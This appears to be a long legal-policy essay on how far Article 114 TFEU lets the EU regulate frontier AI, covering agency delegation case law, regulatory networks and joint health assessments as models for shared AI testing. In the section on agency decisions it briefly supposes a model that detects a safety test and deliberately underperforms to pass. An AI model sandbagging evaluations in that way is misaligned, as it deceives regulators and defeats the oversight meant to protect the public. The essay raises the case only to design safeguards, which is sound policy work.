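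A government may cite public security to keep a strict AI rule after the EU has harmonised the field, but not to introduce one. If it then discovered a new danger in a model, it could rarely meet the conditions of paragraph 5, because the danger would seldom concern the environment or workplaces and would almost never be specific to one country. It would have to rely on a safeguard clause in the EU law or persuade the Commission to act. Cautious governments therefore have a reason to legislate before the EU does, and the drafters of an EU law have a strong reason to include a safeguard clause.

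### Combining Article 114 with another article

A law can cite Article 114 alongside a second article only if their legislative procedures are compatible. In the 1991 titanium dioxide case, the procedures under the market and environment articles were incompatible, and the Court chose the market article alone, partly because it gave Parliament a larger role.

Many treaty articles now use the ordinary legislative procedure, which makes it easier to base one law on more than one article. The EU's 2023 Chips Act rests on both Article 114 and Article 173, which covers industry and excludes harmonisation. One part of the Act supports investment in semiconductor technology, and other parts set common rules on production facilities and on monitoring supply. A frontier AI law could similarly fund testing laboratories under Article 173 and require developers to use them under Article 114.

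However, citing a second article does not widen the power granted by the first. If a ban failed the Article 114 conditions, adding the health article's power to adopt incentive measures would not make the ban lawful, because neither article would authorise it.

### An example: tests of 30 and 90 days

Suppose country A requires 30 days of testing before a frontier model goes on sale and country B requires 90. Each accepts only its own test, and testing costs €20,000 a day. A developer that wants to sell in both countries must pay for 120 days of testing, or €2.4 million. Even if it runs the tests side by side, it can lawfully sell the model in A from day 30 but must wait another 60 days to sell it in B.

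This easily meets the first two conditions. The EU could respond with a common 60-day test and a certificate that every member state must accept. The developer would pay €1.2 million and launch everywhere on day 60. Customers in A would wait 30 days longer than before, and those in B would wait 30 days less.

The EU could choose 90 days rather than a compromise, at a cost of €1.8 million, because Article 114(3) calls for a high level of protection and a single certificate would still remove the barrier. Any legal challenge would then probably focus on proportionality. The longer test would be harder to defend if evidence showed that the last 30 days almost never revealed a new danger. But the Court gives the legislature broad discretion on complex technical questions and generally intervenes only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate.

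A small drafting choice could ruin the scheme, such as making 60 days a minimum and letting B keep its own 90-day test, with no duty to admit models that hold the EU certificate. The developer might then pay for 150 days of testing, or €3 million, and still be unable to sell in B before day 90. That would be worse than having no EU law, and it would repeat the flaw in the 1998 tobacco directive.

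Suppose member state A bans the training of models above a certain size, member state B allows it, and a company wants to train such a model only for its own research, without selling it or offering access to it. Nothing crosses a border, so the difference between the two laws does not obstruct trade in the model. If no other member state has a ban or is likely to adopt one, the claim that national laws are diverging is also weak.

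The EU would have to argue from competition. The titanium dioxide rules support that argument, because they also governed how factories operated rather than what they sold. If a company in B used its internal model to cut a €500 million development bill by a fifth, a rival in A would face a €100 million disadvantage, which a court could not easily call remote. But the argument works only when the model helps to make something the company sells, so it does not cover a pure experiment, however dangerous.

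Under Tobacco Advertising I, a measure may also include rules that do not themselves remove obstacles, if they are necessary to stop companies from evading the rules that do. For example, a developer might avoid the release test by keeping a model in-house and selling only the work it produces. The EU could plausibly extend the test, or a power to halt the model, to cover that. This reasoning does not cover a model that serves no customers, directly or indirectly, because its developer is not evading the test. Article 114 can therefore support many halt orders connected with the market, but it is weakest as a basis for halting a dangerous training run with no foreseeable product, which is the order a safety body might most want to issue.

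### Has Article 114 become a power to regulate anything?

Critics think the conditions have become too easy to meet. The legal scholar Stephen Weatherill called the Court's case law a "drafting guide" in 2011, because it shows the legislature which phrases to put in the preamble to satisfy the judges. National laws differ on almost everything, and likely future differences count too, so the EU can sometimes act before the states do. Under *Swedish Match*, it can even ban a product as a way of improving the market. The effect on health policy has been large. EU rules on food, tobacco and medicines all rely on a market power. Bartlett (2016), in *The EU's Competence Gap in Public Health and Non-Communicable Disease Policy*, describes how the EU has used other legal bases to pursue disease policies that its health article does not allow.

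This objection concerns democracy as well as legal technique. Governments that deliberately refused to give the EU power over a subject may find that a qualified majority can regulate it anyway. Bartlett acknowledges that they mind because habits such as drinking and smoking are part of national culture, and because many governments doubt that EU institutions understand social policy well enough to intervene.

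One reply is that the Court limited the EU's powers when it ruled on the 1998 directive. It required an appreciable distortion of competition because those powers would otherwise be "practically unlimited", and the legislature had to give up its ban on posters and cinema advertising. National governments also vote on every measure in the Council. Bartlett adds the practical argument that multinational companies can use the same resources in many countries at once, and no state can deal with them alone. He is writing about tobacco, alcohol and food companies, but the point applies at least as well to the few firms that build frontier models.

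Both sides are partly right, because the conditions do little to stop the EU from entering a field but do limit what it can regulate there. The EU legislature legislated on tobacco again within three years and kept most of the bans that mattered for cross-border media. The criticism has little force against rules on AI release testing, because developers offer the same model in many countries at once and differing tests would be a real obstacle. It has much more force against rules on research that never reaches a customer.

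Hungary has put the critics' argument to the Court in a challenge to the European Media Freedom Act, a 2024 regulation that protects journalists and media pluralism under Article 114. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-486/24* (2024), Hungary argues that the Act's real aim is to promote democracy and the rule of law, that it does not identify the obstacles to trade it is meant to remove, and that it intrudes on culture and national security. The first argument resembles Germany's "centre of gravity" argument and will probably fail if the market conditions are met. The second is more serious because it disputes whether those conditions are met. If the Court rules that the legislature must identify specific obstacles, the drafters of a frontier AI law would have to document how national tests differ and what the differences cost.

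The case was still pending on 27 January 2026, according to Liberties (2026), a civil liberties group that prepared observations on it, but its status since then is unconfirmed. Viktor Orbán, whose government brought the case, lost power in April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Hungary urges EU parliament to drop lawsuit over funds release*. The new government has dropped two other actions, both over military aid to Ukraine, according to *Суд ЕС удовлетворил запрос Венгрии об отзыве жалоб по финансированию ВСУ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. If it drops this case too, the Court will not rule on Hungary's arguments in it.

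## Can a power to harmonise also create a body that issues binding rules?

Article 114 TFEU lets the EU align national laws, and the EU has used it to found agencies, even though founding an agency does not in itself align any laws. The United Kingdom, while it was a member, argued before the Court of Justice three times that the article did not cover central bodies and procedures, and it lost each time. The Court has been stricter about what an agency may decide once it exists, because the treaties give the main powers to make binding rules to the EU's institutions, which do not include agencies.

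### An agency that only advises

The European Parliament and Council set up the European Network and Information Security Agency, or ENISA, through *Regulation (EC) No 460/2004* (2004), which cites the predecessor of Article 114. ENISA collected information on risks to computer networks, advised the Commission and national governments, and encouraged common methods for handling security problems, but it could not issue binding orders.

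The United Kingdom objected to ENISA's legal basis but not to its tasks, and even called a European centre of expertise desirable. It preferred the predecessor of today's Article 352 to the market article. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the market article needed only a qualified majority, whereas the predecessor of Article 352 gave every government a veto and Parliament only a right to be consulted.

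The British government argued that a measure harmonises only if all the member states could have achieved the same result by passing identical laws at the same time. No national parliament can found an EU agency, so, on this test, founding one is not harmonisation. The government added that non-binding advice might make national laws diverge further, since each regulator could follow or ignore it. The European Parliament answered that ENISA was a form of "low-intensity approximation" because it would help national regulators apply existing EU law in the same way.

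The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt the British test in *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland v European Parliament* (2006). It held that the legislature may choose how to harmonise, particularly in technically complex fields, including by setting up a body to support the process. But the body's tasks must be "closely linked" to the subject matter of the harmonising laws.

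ENISA met this condition because the EU had already adopted a framework directive on electronic communications and several more specific directives, many of which dealt with security. One required providers of public communications services to take appropriate measures to protect those services. National regulators applied these rules to complex, fast-changing technology, so the legislature could foresee that they would apply them differently. Advice from a single independent source might prevent that. The Court also noted that the legislature had created ENISA for only five years and had told the Commission to evaluate it before anyone decided whether to extend its term.

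A frontier AI agency would therefore need to be linked to a harmonising law. The AI Act already sets common rules for general-purpose models, and an agency that helped authorities test models under those rules would easily meet this requirement. The British government's doubts about divergence would also be less persuasive for AI than they were for networks in 2004, because few national authorities have their own settled methods to defend. An agency that studied military systems, or experiments unconnected to any product, would find it much harder to show a link to a harmonising law.

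ENISA was an easy case, however, because the agency had little power. The Court referred to "non-binding supporting and framework measures", which left open whether Article 114 could also support an agency that can give orders.

### Meroni and Romano

The limits on what an agency may decide come from two older cases that had nothing to do with the market article.

In the 1950s, the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of today's Commission, let two private-law bodies run a scrap metal scheme and calculate how much each steelmaker had to pay. An Italian steelmaker, Meroni, challenged a demand for payment, and the Court annulled the demand in *Meroni v High Authority* (9/56, 1958). The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers, because judges can check their use against objective criteria. It may not delegate wide discretion,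 because that would shift responsibility for policy to a body that the treaty never entrusted with it. The institution also cannot delegate powers it does not have, or exempt the delegate from duties that bind the institution itself, such as giving reasons.

*Romano* (98/80, 1981) concerned a man's invalidity pension in Belgium. A committee of national social security officials had decided which exchange rate to use when a migrant worker drew benefits in two currencies. The Court held that the Council could not empower such a committee to adopt acts with the force of law. Read literally, the judgment would bar any agency from writing general binding rules, even technical ones.

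### The power to ban short selling

A short seller sells shares he does not own, hoping to buy them later at a lower price and keep the difference. In a panic, many such sales can quickly push down a bank's share price. After the financial crisis, the EU harmonised its rules on short selling, and Article 28 of the 2012 regulation let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, restrict or ban the practice directly. ESMA's measures bound traders and prevailed over earlier measures by national regulators. The United Kingdom, home to Europe's largest financial centre, opposed the article in negotiations and later asked the Court to annul it.

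Advocate General Jääskinen agreed with the British government that Article 114 was the wrong legal basis for Article 28 of the Short Selling Regulation, and thought Article 28 should fall. According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Advocate General Jääskinen considers that Article 28 of the Short Selling Regulation* (2013), he accepted that agencies set up under Article 114 may take binding decisions, but only if those decisions contribute to harmonisation or amount to it. He thought ESMA's decisions under Article 28 did neither. ESMA would step in when a national regulator had done nothing, or had done something ESMA thought inadequate, and he said this replaced national decisions rather than harmonising them. He suggested Article 352 as the legal basis instead. He sided with the legislature on delegation, though, because it had made the essential value judgments itself and had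 left ESMA to apply them.

The Court upheld Article 28 on every point in January 2014. Its press release, *The power of the European Securities and Markets Authority* (2014), lists the conditions that persuaded it:

- ESMA may act only against a threat to financial markets or to the stability of the financial system, and only if the threat has cross-border implications.
- National regulators must have failed to act, or must have acted inadequately.
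- ESMA must consider how far its measure would address the threat or help national regulators to monitor it. It must also make sure that traders cannot escape by moving their business, and that the harm to the market is not out of proportion to the benefit.
- ESMA must consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the whole financial system, and notify the national regulators concerned.
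- ESMA must review each measure at least every three months, so no measure can become permanent by neglect.
- The Commission may adopt further rules that specify when a threat exists.

The Court found that these limits made ESMA's powers "precisely delineated and amenable to judicial review", and so compatible with *Meroni*. ESMA must still judge whether a fall in prices threatens the financial system and whether a ban would do more harm than good. The Court evidently tolerates such expert judgement if the law fixes the purpose, the trigger and the duration.

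*Romano* helped the British government less than it had hoped. The Court reasoned that agencies must be able to adopt acts of general application, because it can now review such acts when agencies adopt them. It used a similar argument about Articles 290 and 291 TFEU, which let the legislature delegate rule-making to the Commission. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU* (2014) explains that these articles are not exhaustive, so the legislature may also give an agency some decisions that need technical expertise.

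The Court held that aligning general laws is sometimes not enough to keep a market unified, and that harmonisation under Article 114 can then include measures about a specific product and even decisions addressed to individual firms. It stressed that Article 28 belonged to a wider set of common rules and was a last resort. This does not fully answer Jääskinen, who could have accepted all of it and still asked how overriding a regulator aligns any law. *The European Court of Justice selling us short* criticises the judgment for being brief and not properly engaging with his arguments. Others welcomed the result. *A Judicial Re-Thinking on the Delegation of Powers to European Agencies* (2019) concludes that the Court made *Meroni* more flexible and left *Romano* behind, and Stanley, in *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets*, saw "unequivocal support" for an expansive view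 of EU competence.

### Who takes the decision when a bank fails

Later cases on failing banks show that *Meroni* still has force. Within a day of the short-selling ruling, Repasi (2014) asked in *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice* what the ruling meant for the Single Resolution Board, which the EU was then planning. The Board is now the EU agency that draws up plans, called resolution schemes, for rescuing or breaking up large failing banks. On 7 June 2017 it adopted a scheme for the Spanish bank Banco Popular, whose shareholders lost their entire investment. The Commission endorsed the scheme the same day.

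In *Commission v Single Resolution Board* (C-551/22 P, June 2024), the Court held that shareholders suing the Board had challenged the wrong act. According to Mondaq's *No standing without direct legal effect*, the Board's scheme has no binding legal effects by itself, while the Commission's endorsement does. The reason goes back to *Meroni*. Deciding whether to rescue a bank, and at whose expense, involves considerable discretion, and the endorsement leaves responsibility for that choice with an EU institution.

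This can make it hard to get into court at all. In *Judgment of the Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2025), the Court treated the Board's scheme as a preparatory act that nobody can challenge, and found that the Commission's endorsement did not concern Sberbank of Russia directly enough for the bank to challenge that either.

A decision not to intervene, by contrast, does not need the Commission's approval. ABLV, a Latvian bank that collapsed in 2018, argued that the Single Resolution Board could not refuse to rescue it without that approval. ABLV lost in December 2025, according to MLex's *ABLV loses ECJ appeal over Single Resolution Board's no-resolution decision* (2025), and the Board reported that the Court found its power to refuse consistent with *Meroni*. A plausible explanation is that a refusal leaves the bank to ordinary national law, whereas a resolution scheme imposes an EU solution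 on its owners and creditors.

### From an agency's draft to a binding rule

When an EU agency may not legislate, the standard way to make detailed rules is for the agency to do the technical work and the Commission to adopt the result.

The Court approved an arrangement of this kind for food. Smoke flavourings are made from condensed wood smoke, and some may be toxic. A 2003 regulation allowed only those on an EU list but did not include the list. The United Kingdom argued that the regulation harmonised nothing, because nobody could tell from it whether a given flavouring was legal. In *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland v European Parliament* (2005), the Court accepted that the EU may harmonise in stages on two conditions. The legislature must settle the essential elements in the law itself, and the procedure for filling in the rest must lead to a common result, with precise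 limits on the Commission's powers.

The regulation met both. It required proof that a flavouring posed no risk to health and did not mislead consumers, and it set conditions for the wood and the production process. A manufacturer applied through a national authority, and the European Food Safety Authority, an EU agency, then had six months to give a scientific opinion. The Commission had three more months to draft a decision, which went to a committee of national officials. An authorisation was valid throughout the EU for ten years.

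Financial regulators use a more elaborate version to write general rules, known as technical standards. EU law on short selling, for example, requires traders to report large short positions but leaves details of the report to a standard. The steps are these:

1. Parliament and the Council put the main duty in a law, say which details are missing and ask ESMA to draft them. The draft may not contain policy choices.
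2. ESMA writes the draft and normally consults the public. Its board, on which the national regulators sit, adopts the draft by qualified majority.
3. The Commission has three months to decide whether to accept the draft. If it wants changes, it must send the draft back with reasons, and ESMA has six weeks to respond. The Commission can then adopt its own version or reject the standard.
4. The Commission adopts the standard as a delegated act or an implementing act. The standard now binds firms in every member state.

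Under Article 290 TFEU, a delegated act supplements or amends non-essential parts of a law. It must be general, so the Commission cannot use one to give an order to a single company. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation. It can let either Parliament or the Council withdraw the delegation, or veto an act within a fixed period. For financial standards, that period is generally three months and can be extended.

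The Commission recognises a health emergency through an implementing act under Article 291. Such an act sets uniform conditions for applying a law, and it can be a decision addressed to one company. Parliament cannot veto it, so the main check is usually a committee of national officials.

This procedure preserves the *Meroni* doctrine but makes it harder for companies to contest the technical work. The legal scholar Costa points out that an agency's draft is legally only preparatory, so the courts will generally not review it. A company that thinks a standard rests on bad science has to wait until the Commission adopts it, and then show that it has standing to sue.

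### What a frontier AI agency could decide

Suppose the EU adopts a law under Article 114 that bans developers from releasing any frontier model that substantially helps with attacks on power grids or hospitals. The law requires a common test before release and creates an agency to run it. The cases above give a fairly good idea of what the agency could do on its own.

| Decision | Who could take it | Nearest precedent |
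|---|---|---|
| Run an alert network and advise governments | The agency | ENISA |
| Refuse release to a model that fails a test with a fixed pass mark | The agency | Short selling |
| Halt a model for a limited time in an emergency | The agency, under strict conditions | Short selling |
| Halt a model indefinitely after weighing its risks against its benefits | The Commission, on the agency's proposal | Single Resolution Board |
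| Add a new test | The Commission, on the agency's draft | Financial technical standards |
| Decide how much risk is acceptable | Parliament and the Council | Smoke Flavourings |

An agency can lawfully make decisions against a single developer if the law leaves it little to decide beyond the facts. Suppose the law forbids the release of any model that completes more than 20% of the simulated attacks in a test. If a model completes 26%, the agency refuses it, and a court can check the result. If another model completes 18%, but the testers suspect that it detected the test and deliberately underperformed, the agency may want to refuse it as well. It could do so with little legal risk only if the law provided for such cases, for instance by letting it refuse a model that shows specified signs of deliberate underperformance. A power to refuse any model the agency considers unsafe would look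 much more like the discretion that *Meroni* forbids.

For emergency halts, the drafters could copy Article 28 almost line by line. The agency could act only against a serious threat that crosses borders, after the responsible national authority had failed to deal with it, and would have to review its order every three months. The law would also need to give a national authority the power to halt a model. Otherwise, the agency would be the only body able to act, and the scheme would lose one of the limits that persuaded the Court. Article 114 would not support an order against a training run with no connection to the market, however carefully the law was drafted and whoever issued the order.

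New tests are technical standards as long as they measure something the legislature has already decided to control. If the law covers only attacks on infrastructure, a better simulation of an attack on a hospital network would qualify, but a test for whether a model can manipulate voters would not, because adding it would widen the law's purpose. The Commission could adjust the 20% pass mark by delegated act if the law allowed it and gave criteria, but the choice between tolerating a small risk and none belongs in the law itself.

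### Agency or Commission?

The Commission's AI Office already supervises general-purpose models, so a new agency has to offer something the Commission cannot.

Supporters of an agency would argue first that it would be more independent than the Commission. The Commission negotiates trade agreements with the United States, where many leading developers are based, and it also wants Europe to have its own AI industry. Either interest could make it reluctant to find against a developer. An agency director with a fixed term and a separate budget has less reason to care about a tariff dispute. National authorities would sit on the agency's board, as they do at ESMA, and might trust its tests more because they had helped design them.

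The bank cases weaken this argument but do not defeat it. If the Commission must endorse every decision that involves real discretion, a government or company that wants to interfere can lobby the Commission. But the Commission would find it awkward to clear a model that the agency had publicly found dangerous, especially if it had to publish its reasons by law. Independent testing can therefore be valuable even when the Commission makes the final decision.

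Part of the case for the Commission is that the legislature can give it implementing powers directly under the Treaty, including powers that involve weighing competing interests. This raises no *Meroni* problem because the Commission is an institution. The Commission is also easier to hold to account. Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign through a motion of censure, and a developer that receives a Commission decision knows whom to sue. If two bodies are involved, each may blame the other for a bad decision, and an affected company may struggle, as Sberbank did, to find an act it can challenge.

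Speed is a weaker argument for either side than it seems. The Commission can endorse an agency's decision quickly. It endorsed the Banco Popular scheme within a day, under a regulation that gives it 24 hours to do so, and an AI law could set the same deadline. Approving new tests would take longer, because the procedure for technical standards usually takes many months, and developers may release several models in that time. The legislature could shorten the process by fixing what the tests must measure and letting the agency update individual test questions on its own, which would also keep the questions secret from developers.

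The better design is probably an agency that runs the tests, publishes its findings and has a narrow power to order temporary halts, while the Commission takes any lasting decision. This is worth doing only if the EU pays for staff who can test frontier models. Without them, the Commission would be endorsing findings that neither body could defend, and a developer with better engineers would have a good chance of persuading a court that the agency had got its facts wrong.

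## How do health and regulatory networks turn joint work into binding rules?

The EU often leaves regulation to national authorities and links them through networks. Each network is a board or committee in which officials from every member state do part of the work together. The legal effect of this work varies widely across six such networks, four in health and two in telecoms and data protection. It ranges from guidelines that governments may ignore to decisions that can make a national regulator change its own decision against a particular company.

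The table lists them roughly in order of legal effect. The second column gives the treaty articles that each founding act cites in its opening lines.

| Network | Legal basis | Who sits on it | How it votes | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eHealth Network | Articles 114 and 168 TFEU (Directive 2011/24) | National digital health authorities; membership is voluntary | The directive sets no voting rule | Guidelines that states may ignore |
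| Medical Device Coordination Group | Articles 114 and 168(4)(c) TFEU (Regulation 2017/745) | Experts from each member state; the Commission chairs without a vote | Consensus, otherwise a majority of members | Non-binding guidance, though the Commission can adopt binding specifications after consulting the group |
| Health Technology Assessment Coordination Group | Articles 114 and 168 TFEU (Regulation 2021/2282) | National assessment bodies; the Commission is the secretariat | Consensus, otherwise a simple majority of states; qualified majority for the work programme and annual report | States must give its reports "due consideration" |
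| BEREC (telecoms) | Article 114 TFEU (Regulation 2018/1971) | Senior figures from national regulators; the Commission attends without a vote | Simple majority of members as the general rule | Regulators must take "utmost account" of its guidelines |
| European Medicines Agency, human medicines committee | Articles 95 and 152(4)(b) of the old EC Treaty, now 114 and 168(4)(c) TFEU (Regulation 726/2004) | One member per state and up to five extra experts | Consensus, otherwise a majority of members | An opinion, followed by a binding Commission decision |
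| European Data Protection Board | Article 16 TFEU (Regulation 2016/679) | The head of one authority per state and the EU's own data protection supervisor; the Commission attends without a vote | Simple majority; two thirds for binding decisions in disputes | Binding decisions addressed to national authorities |

Five of the six networks rest at least partly on the internal market article. Unlike the Health Security Committee, none rests only on the power to adopt incentive measures. But the legal basis does not explain the ranking. The eHealth Network and the health technology group rest on the same two articles, yet governments have duties towards only one of these bodies. A treaty article limits the powers that the legislature can give a network, and the legislature often gives it much less than the article allows.

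### Guidance that others make binding

The eHealth Network draws up guidelines on matters such as what a patient summary should contain so that a doctor in another country can use it. Early in 2021 it agreed on technical guidelines for Covid-19 vaccination certificates. That June, Parliament and the Council adopted a regulation that required every member state to issue compatible certificates and let the Commission set the specifications by implementing act. Much of the network's voluntary work therefore became law within months, although the network itself gained no new power.

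The European Health Data Space, a regulation adopted in 2025 under Articles 16 and 114 TFEU, makes a similar change permanent. Every state must connect to a common system for exchanging health records, and the Commission sets the exchange format by implementing act. Companies that sell health record software must meet common requirements. A new board coordinates the authorities, and each state has two representatives on it but one vote. As adopted, the regulation phases in most of these duties between 2027 and 2031. The article that created the eHealth Network lapses in 2031.

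The Medical Device Coordination Group publishes guidance on applying the EU's device rules, including on when software counts as a medical device. Manufacturers may depart from that guidance, but from the start the Commission has also had the power to set binding requirements. If technical standards are missing or inadequate, or public health requires it, the Commission can consult the group and adopt "common specifications" by implementing act. Manufacturers must then comply or show that their own solution is at least as safe and effective. The Commission has used this power for products such as coloured contact lenses and hair-removal lasers. A similar rule would suit AI testing, because a developer could replace the official test with its own if it could prove that its test was better.

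### Taking account of a network's opinion

BEREC, the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications, has more influence over its members. National telecoms regulators must take "utmost account" of its guidelines. The Court of Justice has given that phrase some force, though it does not create a duty to obey. *Koninklijke KPN* (C-28/15, 2016) concerned a Commission recommendation of which regulators also had to take utmost account. The Court held that a national court could depart from the recommendation only for reasons connected with the facts of the case, such as the features of the national market. On that reasoning, a regulator could not depart from BEREC's guidelines simply because it prefers a different policy.

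BEREC's opinion can also determine whether the Commission may issue a binding order, although BEREC cannot issue one itself. When a regulator wants to impose certain obligations on network operators, the Commission can order it to withdraw its draft only if BEREC shares the Commission's serious doubts.

The European Medicines Agency shows how an opinion can control access to a market. A company applies for authorisation, the Agency's committee of national experts assesses the medicine, and the Commission takes a decision that applies throughout the EU. The Commission rarely departs from the committee's opinion, and the 2004 regulation requires it to explain why in detail when it does. Because an EU institution makes the final decision, this arrangement avoids most problems with delegation. It can also be quick. The Brussels Times' *Groundbreaking cancer drug approved in record time under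 EU reforms* reports that the Agency reviewed a pancreatic cancer drug in just over 100 days, against a previous legal limit of 210.

The 1993 regulation that founded the Agency was based on the forerunner of Article 352 TFEU. The regulation that replaced it in 2004 used the treaty articles on the internal market and public health instead, which removed the national veto.

### When a board overrules a national regulator

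Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the data protection authority in the country where a company has its main EU office leads any cross-border investigation. That country is often Ireland, where many American technology firms have their European headquarters. The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, and if it rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute. The Board decides by a two-thirds majority of its members, or by a simple majority if it misses its deadline. The lead authority must then issue a final decision that follows the Board's.

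The Board used this power in the WhatsApp case. Ireland's authority began investigating WhatsApp's transparency in December 2018 and two years later circulated a draft proposing a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Other authorities objected. In 2021 the Board found further infringements and told Ireland to reconsider the amount. Ireland then fined WhatsApp €225 million.

WhatsApp asked the EU's General Court to annul the Board's decision. In December 2022 that court refused to hear the case, reasoning that the decision was only an intermediate step and that WhatsApp could challenge the Irish fine in an Irish court. The Court of Justice reversed this on 10 February 2026 in case C-97/23 P. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR* (2026), the Board had definitively settled its position and the national authorities could not change the result, so WhatsApp could sue.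 The Court sent the case back to the General Court without deciding whether WhatsApp had broken the law or whether the fine was fair.

As in the bank resolution cases, the company had to challenge the act that determined the outcome, which here was the Board's own decision. An AI board with similar powers would have to expect lawsuits from developers and need a written record of the technical evidence that could hold up in court.

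The Board's model would suit a dispute over a halt order, because a country that hosts a large developer may be reluctant to act against it. The legislature could base such a system on Article 114 TFEU instead of Article 16, which covers only personal data. Article 114 is already the legal basis for the financial markets agency ESMA, which can also settle disputes between national regulators with binding effect. But such a system requires national authorities with their own enforcement powers. For general-purpose AI models, the Commission holds those powers, and the AI Board, where member states are represented, mainly advises.

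### How governments weakened joint health assessments

After the EU authorises a medicine, each national health system still decides whether to pay for it. Health technology assessment informs that decision by comparing the new treatment with existing ones. Before 2025, national bodies often repeated the same clinical analysis, and companies had to submit similar data many times. Recital 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/2282* (2021) describes years of voluntary joint assessments as inefficient and little used.

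In January 2018 the Commission proposed to make cooperation compulsory, with Article 114 TFEU as the only legal basis. Joint clinical assessments would eventually have covered medicines that go through the EU's central authorisation procedure and some devices. The proposal would have forbidden states to repeat a joint assessment and required them to "apply" the resulting report in their own procedures. The Commission would also have co-chaired the group of national authorities.

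Parliamentary chambers in Germany, France, Czechia and Poland formally objected on grounds of subsidiarity. That was far fewer than needed to force the Commission to review its proposal, but Germany and France also led the resistance in the Council. The main legal argument concerned Article 168(7) TFEU, which leaves health policy and the allocation of health budgets to the member states. The Commission answered that only the clinical assessment would be shared and that prices would remain national. The objectors doubted that the two could be separated. In Germany, for example, the official finding on how much a drug improves on existing treatment is used directly in price negotiations, so a government that had to accept a shared finding would lose some control over the price.

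Parliament adopted its position in February 2019, but the Council did not agree on a negotiating mandate until March 2021. The two reached a deal that June. At the Council's request, states would only have to take the joint reports into account, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament agree on modalities of future European health*. In return, Parliament secured safeguards against governments quietly ignoring the reports. According to a note from the Council of the European Union, the Council's text on national duties changed little in the final talks, and the main addition was a duty to annex the joint report to the national one.

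The final regulation met the objection in four ways:

- It added Article 168 TFEU to the legal basis. Recital 11 describes the market and health aims as "inseparably linked" and neither as secondary, which closely follows the Court's test for citing two articles.
- It replaced the duty to apply a report with a duty to give it "due consideration". Under recital 31, the report must be among the documents that the national body considers, but its content does not bind anyone.
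- It allowed states to carry out further clinical analyses of their own.
- It removed conclusions from the joint report. The report may describe how well a treatment worked and how certain the evidence is, but it may not judge the treatment's overall value or rank one health outcome above another.

The Commission also lost its role as co-chair. It now runs the secretariat and checks that each report followed the procedure, but does not comment on the content.

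No court ever ruled on the objection, which was probably weaker legally than politically. A duty to use a clinical finding would not set a price, so it might have passed the direct-interference test in the later minimum wage judgment. Frischhut (2025), in *The Missing Keystone of the ‘European Health Union’*, argues that governments transfer health powers when they recognise that they cannot solve a problem alone. This political explanation fits the case well, because Germany and France already had experienced assessment bodies, so they had less to gain than smaller states and more to lose if a joint report was worse than their own.

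Governments did accept one strict duty in Article 13, which forbids them to ask a company for data it has already submitted for the joint assessment. They must also report within 30 days of finishing a national assessment and explain how they used the joint report. The regulation still lets them reach their own conclusions.

### What the first joint assessments show

The duty has applied since 12 January 2025 to new cancer medicines and to advanced therapies, such as gene therapies. It will extend to medicines for rare diseases in 2028 and to other centrally authorised medicines in 2030.

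National bodies from two different countries start each assessment, one as assessor and the other as co-assessor. The states agree on the patients, comparison treatments and outcomes that the report must cover. The company submits its evidence once and may correct factual errors in the draft, but it may not comment on the results. If the states cannot agree on the final report, they add their scientific disagreements to the text and the report counts as endorsed, so one government cannot block it.

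The group has made progress, but slowly. By late June 2026 it had started 18 assessments, completed one and discontinued three, leaving 14 under way, according to Barbuto's *Update from the European Commission on the HTA Regulation* (2026). Fifteen states had served as assessor or co-assessor, so the work was spread beyond a few large countries. Ireland and Germany prepared the first report, on tovorafenib, a drug for childhood brain tumours. The group endorsed it on 30 April 2026, according to *Major milestone under the EU HTA Regulation* (2026), a press release from the Irish assessment body, NCPE. The Commission published it on 9 June, almost 17 months after the duty began to apply. By 1 December the total had reached six reports, according to Redacción Médica's *Europa guía su evaluación de tecnologías sanitarias con el foco en medicamentos* (2026).

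The group has found its workload hard to predict because it depends on when companies apply for authorisation. It expected to start about 50 medicine assessments in 2026, according to CEORL-HNS's *Health technology assessment 2026 work programme adopted* (2025). For 2027 it plans 30 to 35 medicine assessments and four to six device assessments, according to Digi24's *Noi speranțe pentru bolnavii de cancer* (2026).

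The sixth report concerns senaparib, an ovarian cancer drug. According to Digi24, the assessors found that the drug significantly delayed the disease compared with a placebo in patients without certain mutations, but caused more severe side effects. They had too little evidence to compare it properly with similar drugs, so a health ministry that already pays for one of those drugs would still need to do further work. The Commission published the report quickly, 19 days after the EU authorised the drug.

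Two of the discontinued assessments failed because the companies' files lacked required information, as Becaris Publishing's *Two discontinued JCAs reveal emerging evidence standards* explains. A company that fails in this way loses its protection from repeated requests, so each country may ask it for the same data again, but the regulation sets no fine. Even complete files can be difficult to assess because countries use different treatments as their standard. The conference abstract *EU Joint Clinical Assessment in Oncology* (2026) identified variation in the choice of comparison treatment as a theme in 11 of the cases it examined.

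National bodies have begun to use the reports. *First National Assessment of a drug with an EU Joint Clinical Assessment* (NCPE, 2026) describes Ireland's first national assessment to use a joint report, on the gene therapy Itvisma. Germany's Federal Joint Committee (GBA), which decides what statutory health insurance covers, has also brought a joint report into a national procedure, according to its *Europäische Nutzenbewertung von Arzneimitteln*. These cases are some evidence that governments will not ignore non-binding reports. But six reports are too few to show whether the system saves work or leads countries to similar conclusions. The Commission has started an evaluation and plans a public consultation for the end of 2026.

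### What carries over to common AI evaluations

The most useful feature for AI is the separation of findings from judgements. A joint report could state that a model completed 26% of a set of simulated cyberattacks, how uncertain that figure is, and what tools the testers gave the model. Governments that disagree about how much risk to accept could still rely on the same result. They would have to agree in advance on the test conditions, such as the attacker's skill and whether the model's safeguards were switched on, much as health authorities agree on which patients and comparison treatments to consider. Agreement should be easier for AI than for medicines, because a model's ability to attack a hospital network varies less between countries than standard cancer treatment does.

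The rules on submitting evidence once, using assessors from two countries and recording disagreement would also work well for frontier AI. A developer would deal with one testing team instead of 27, and no government could suppress a result it disliked.

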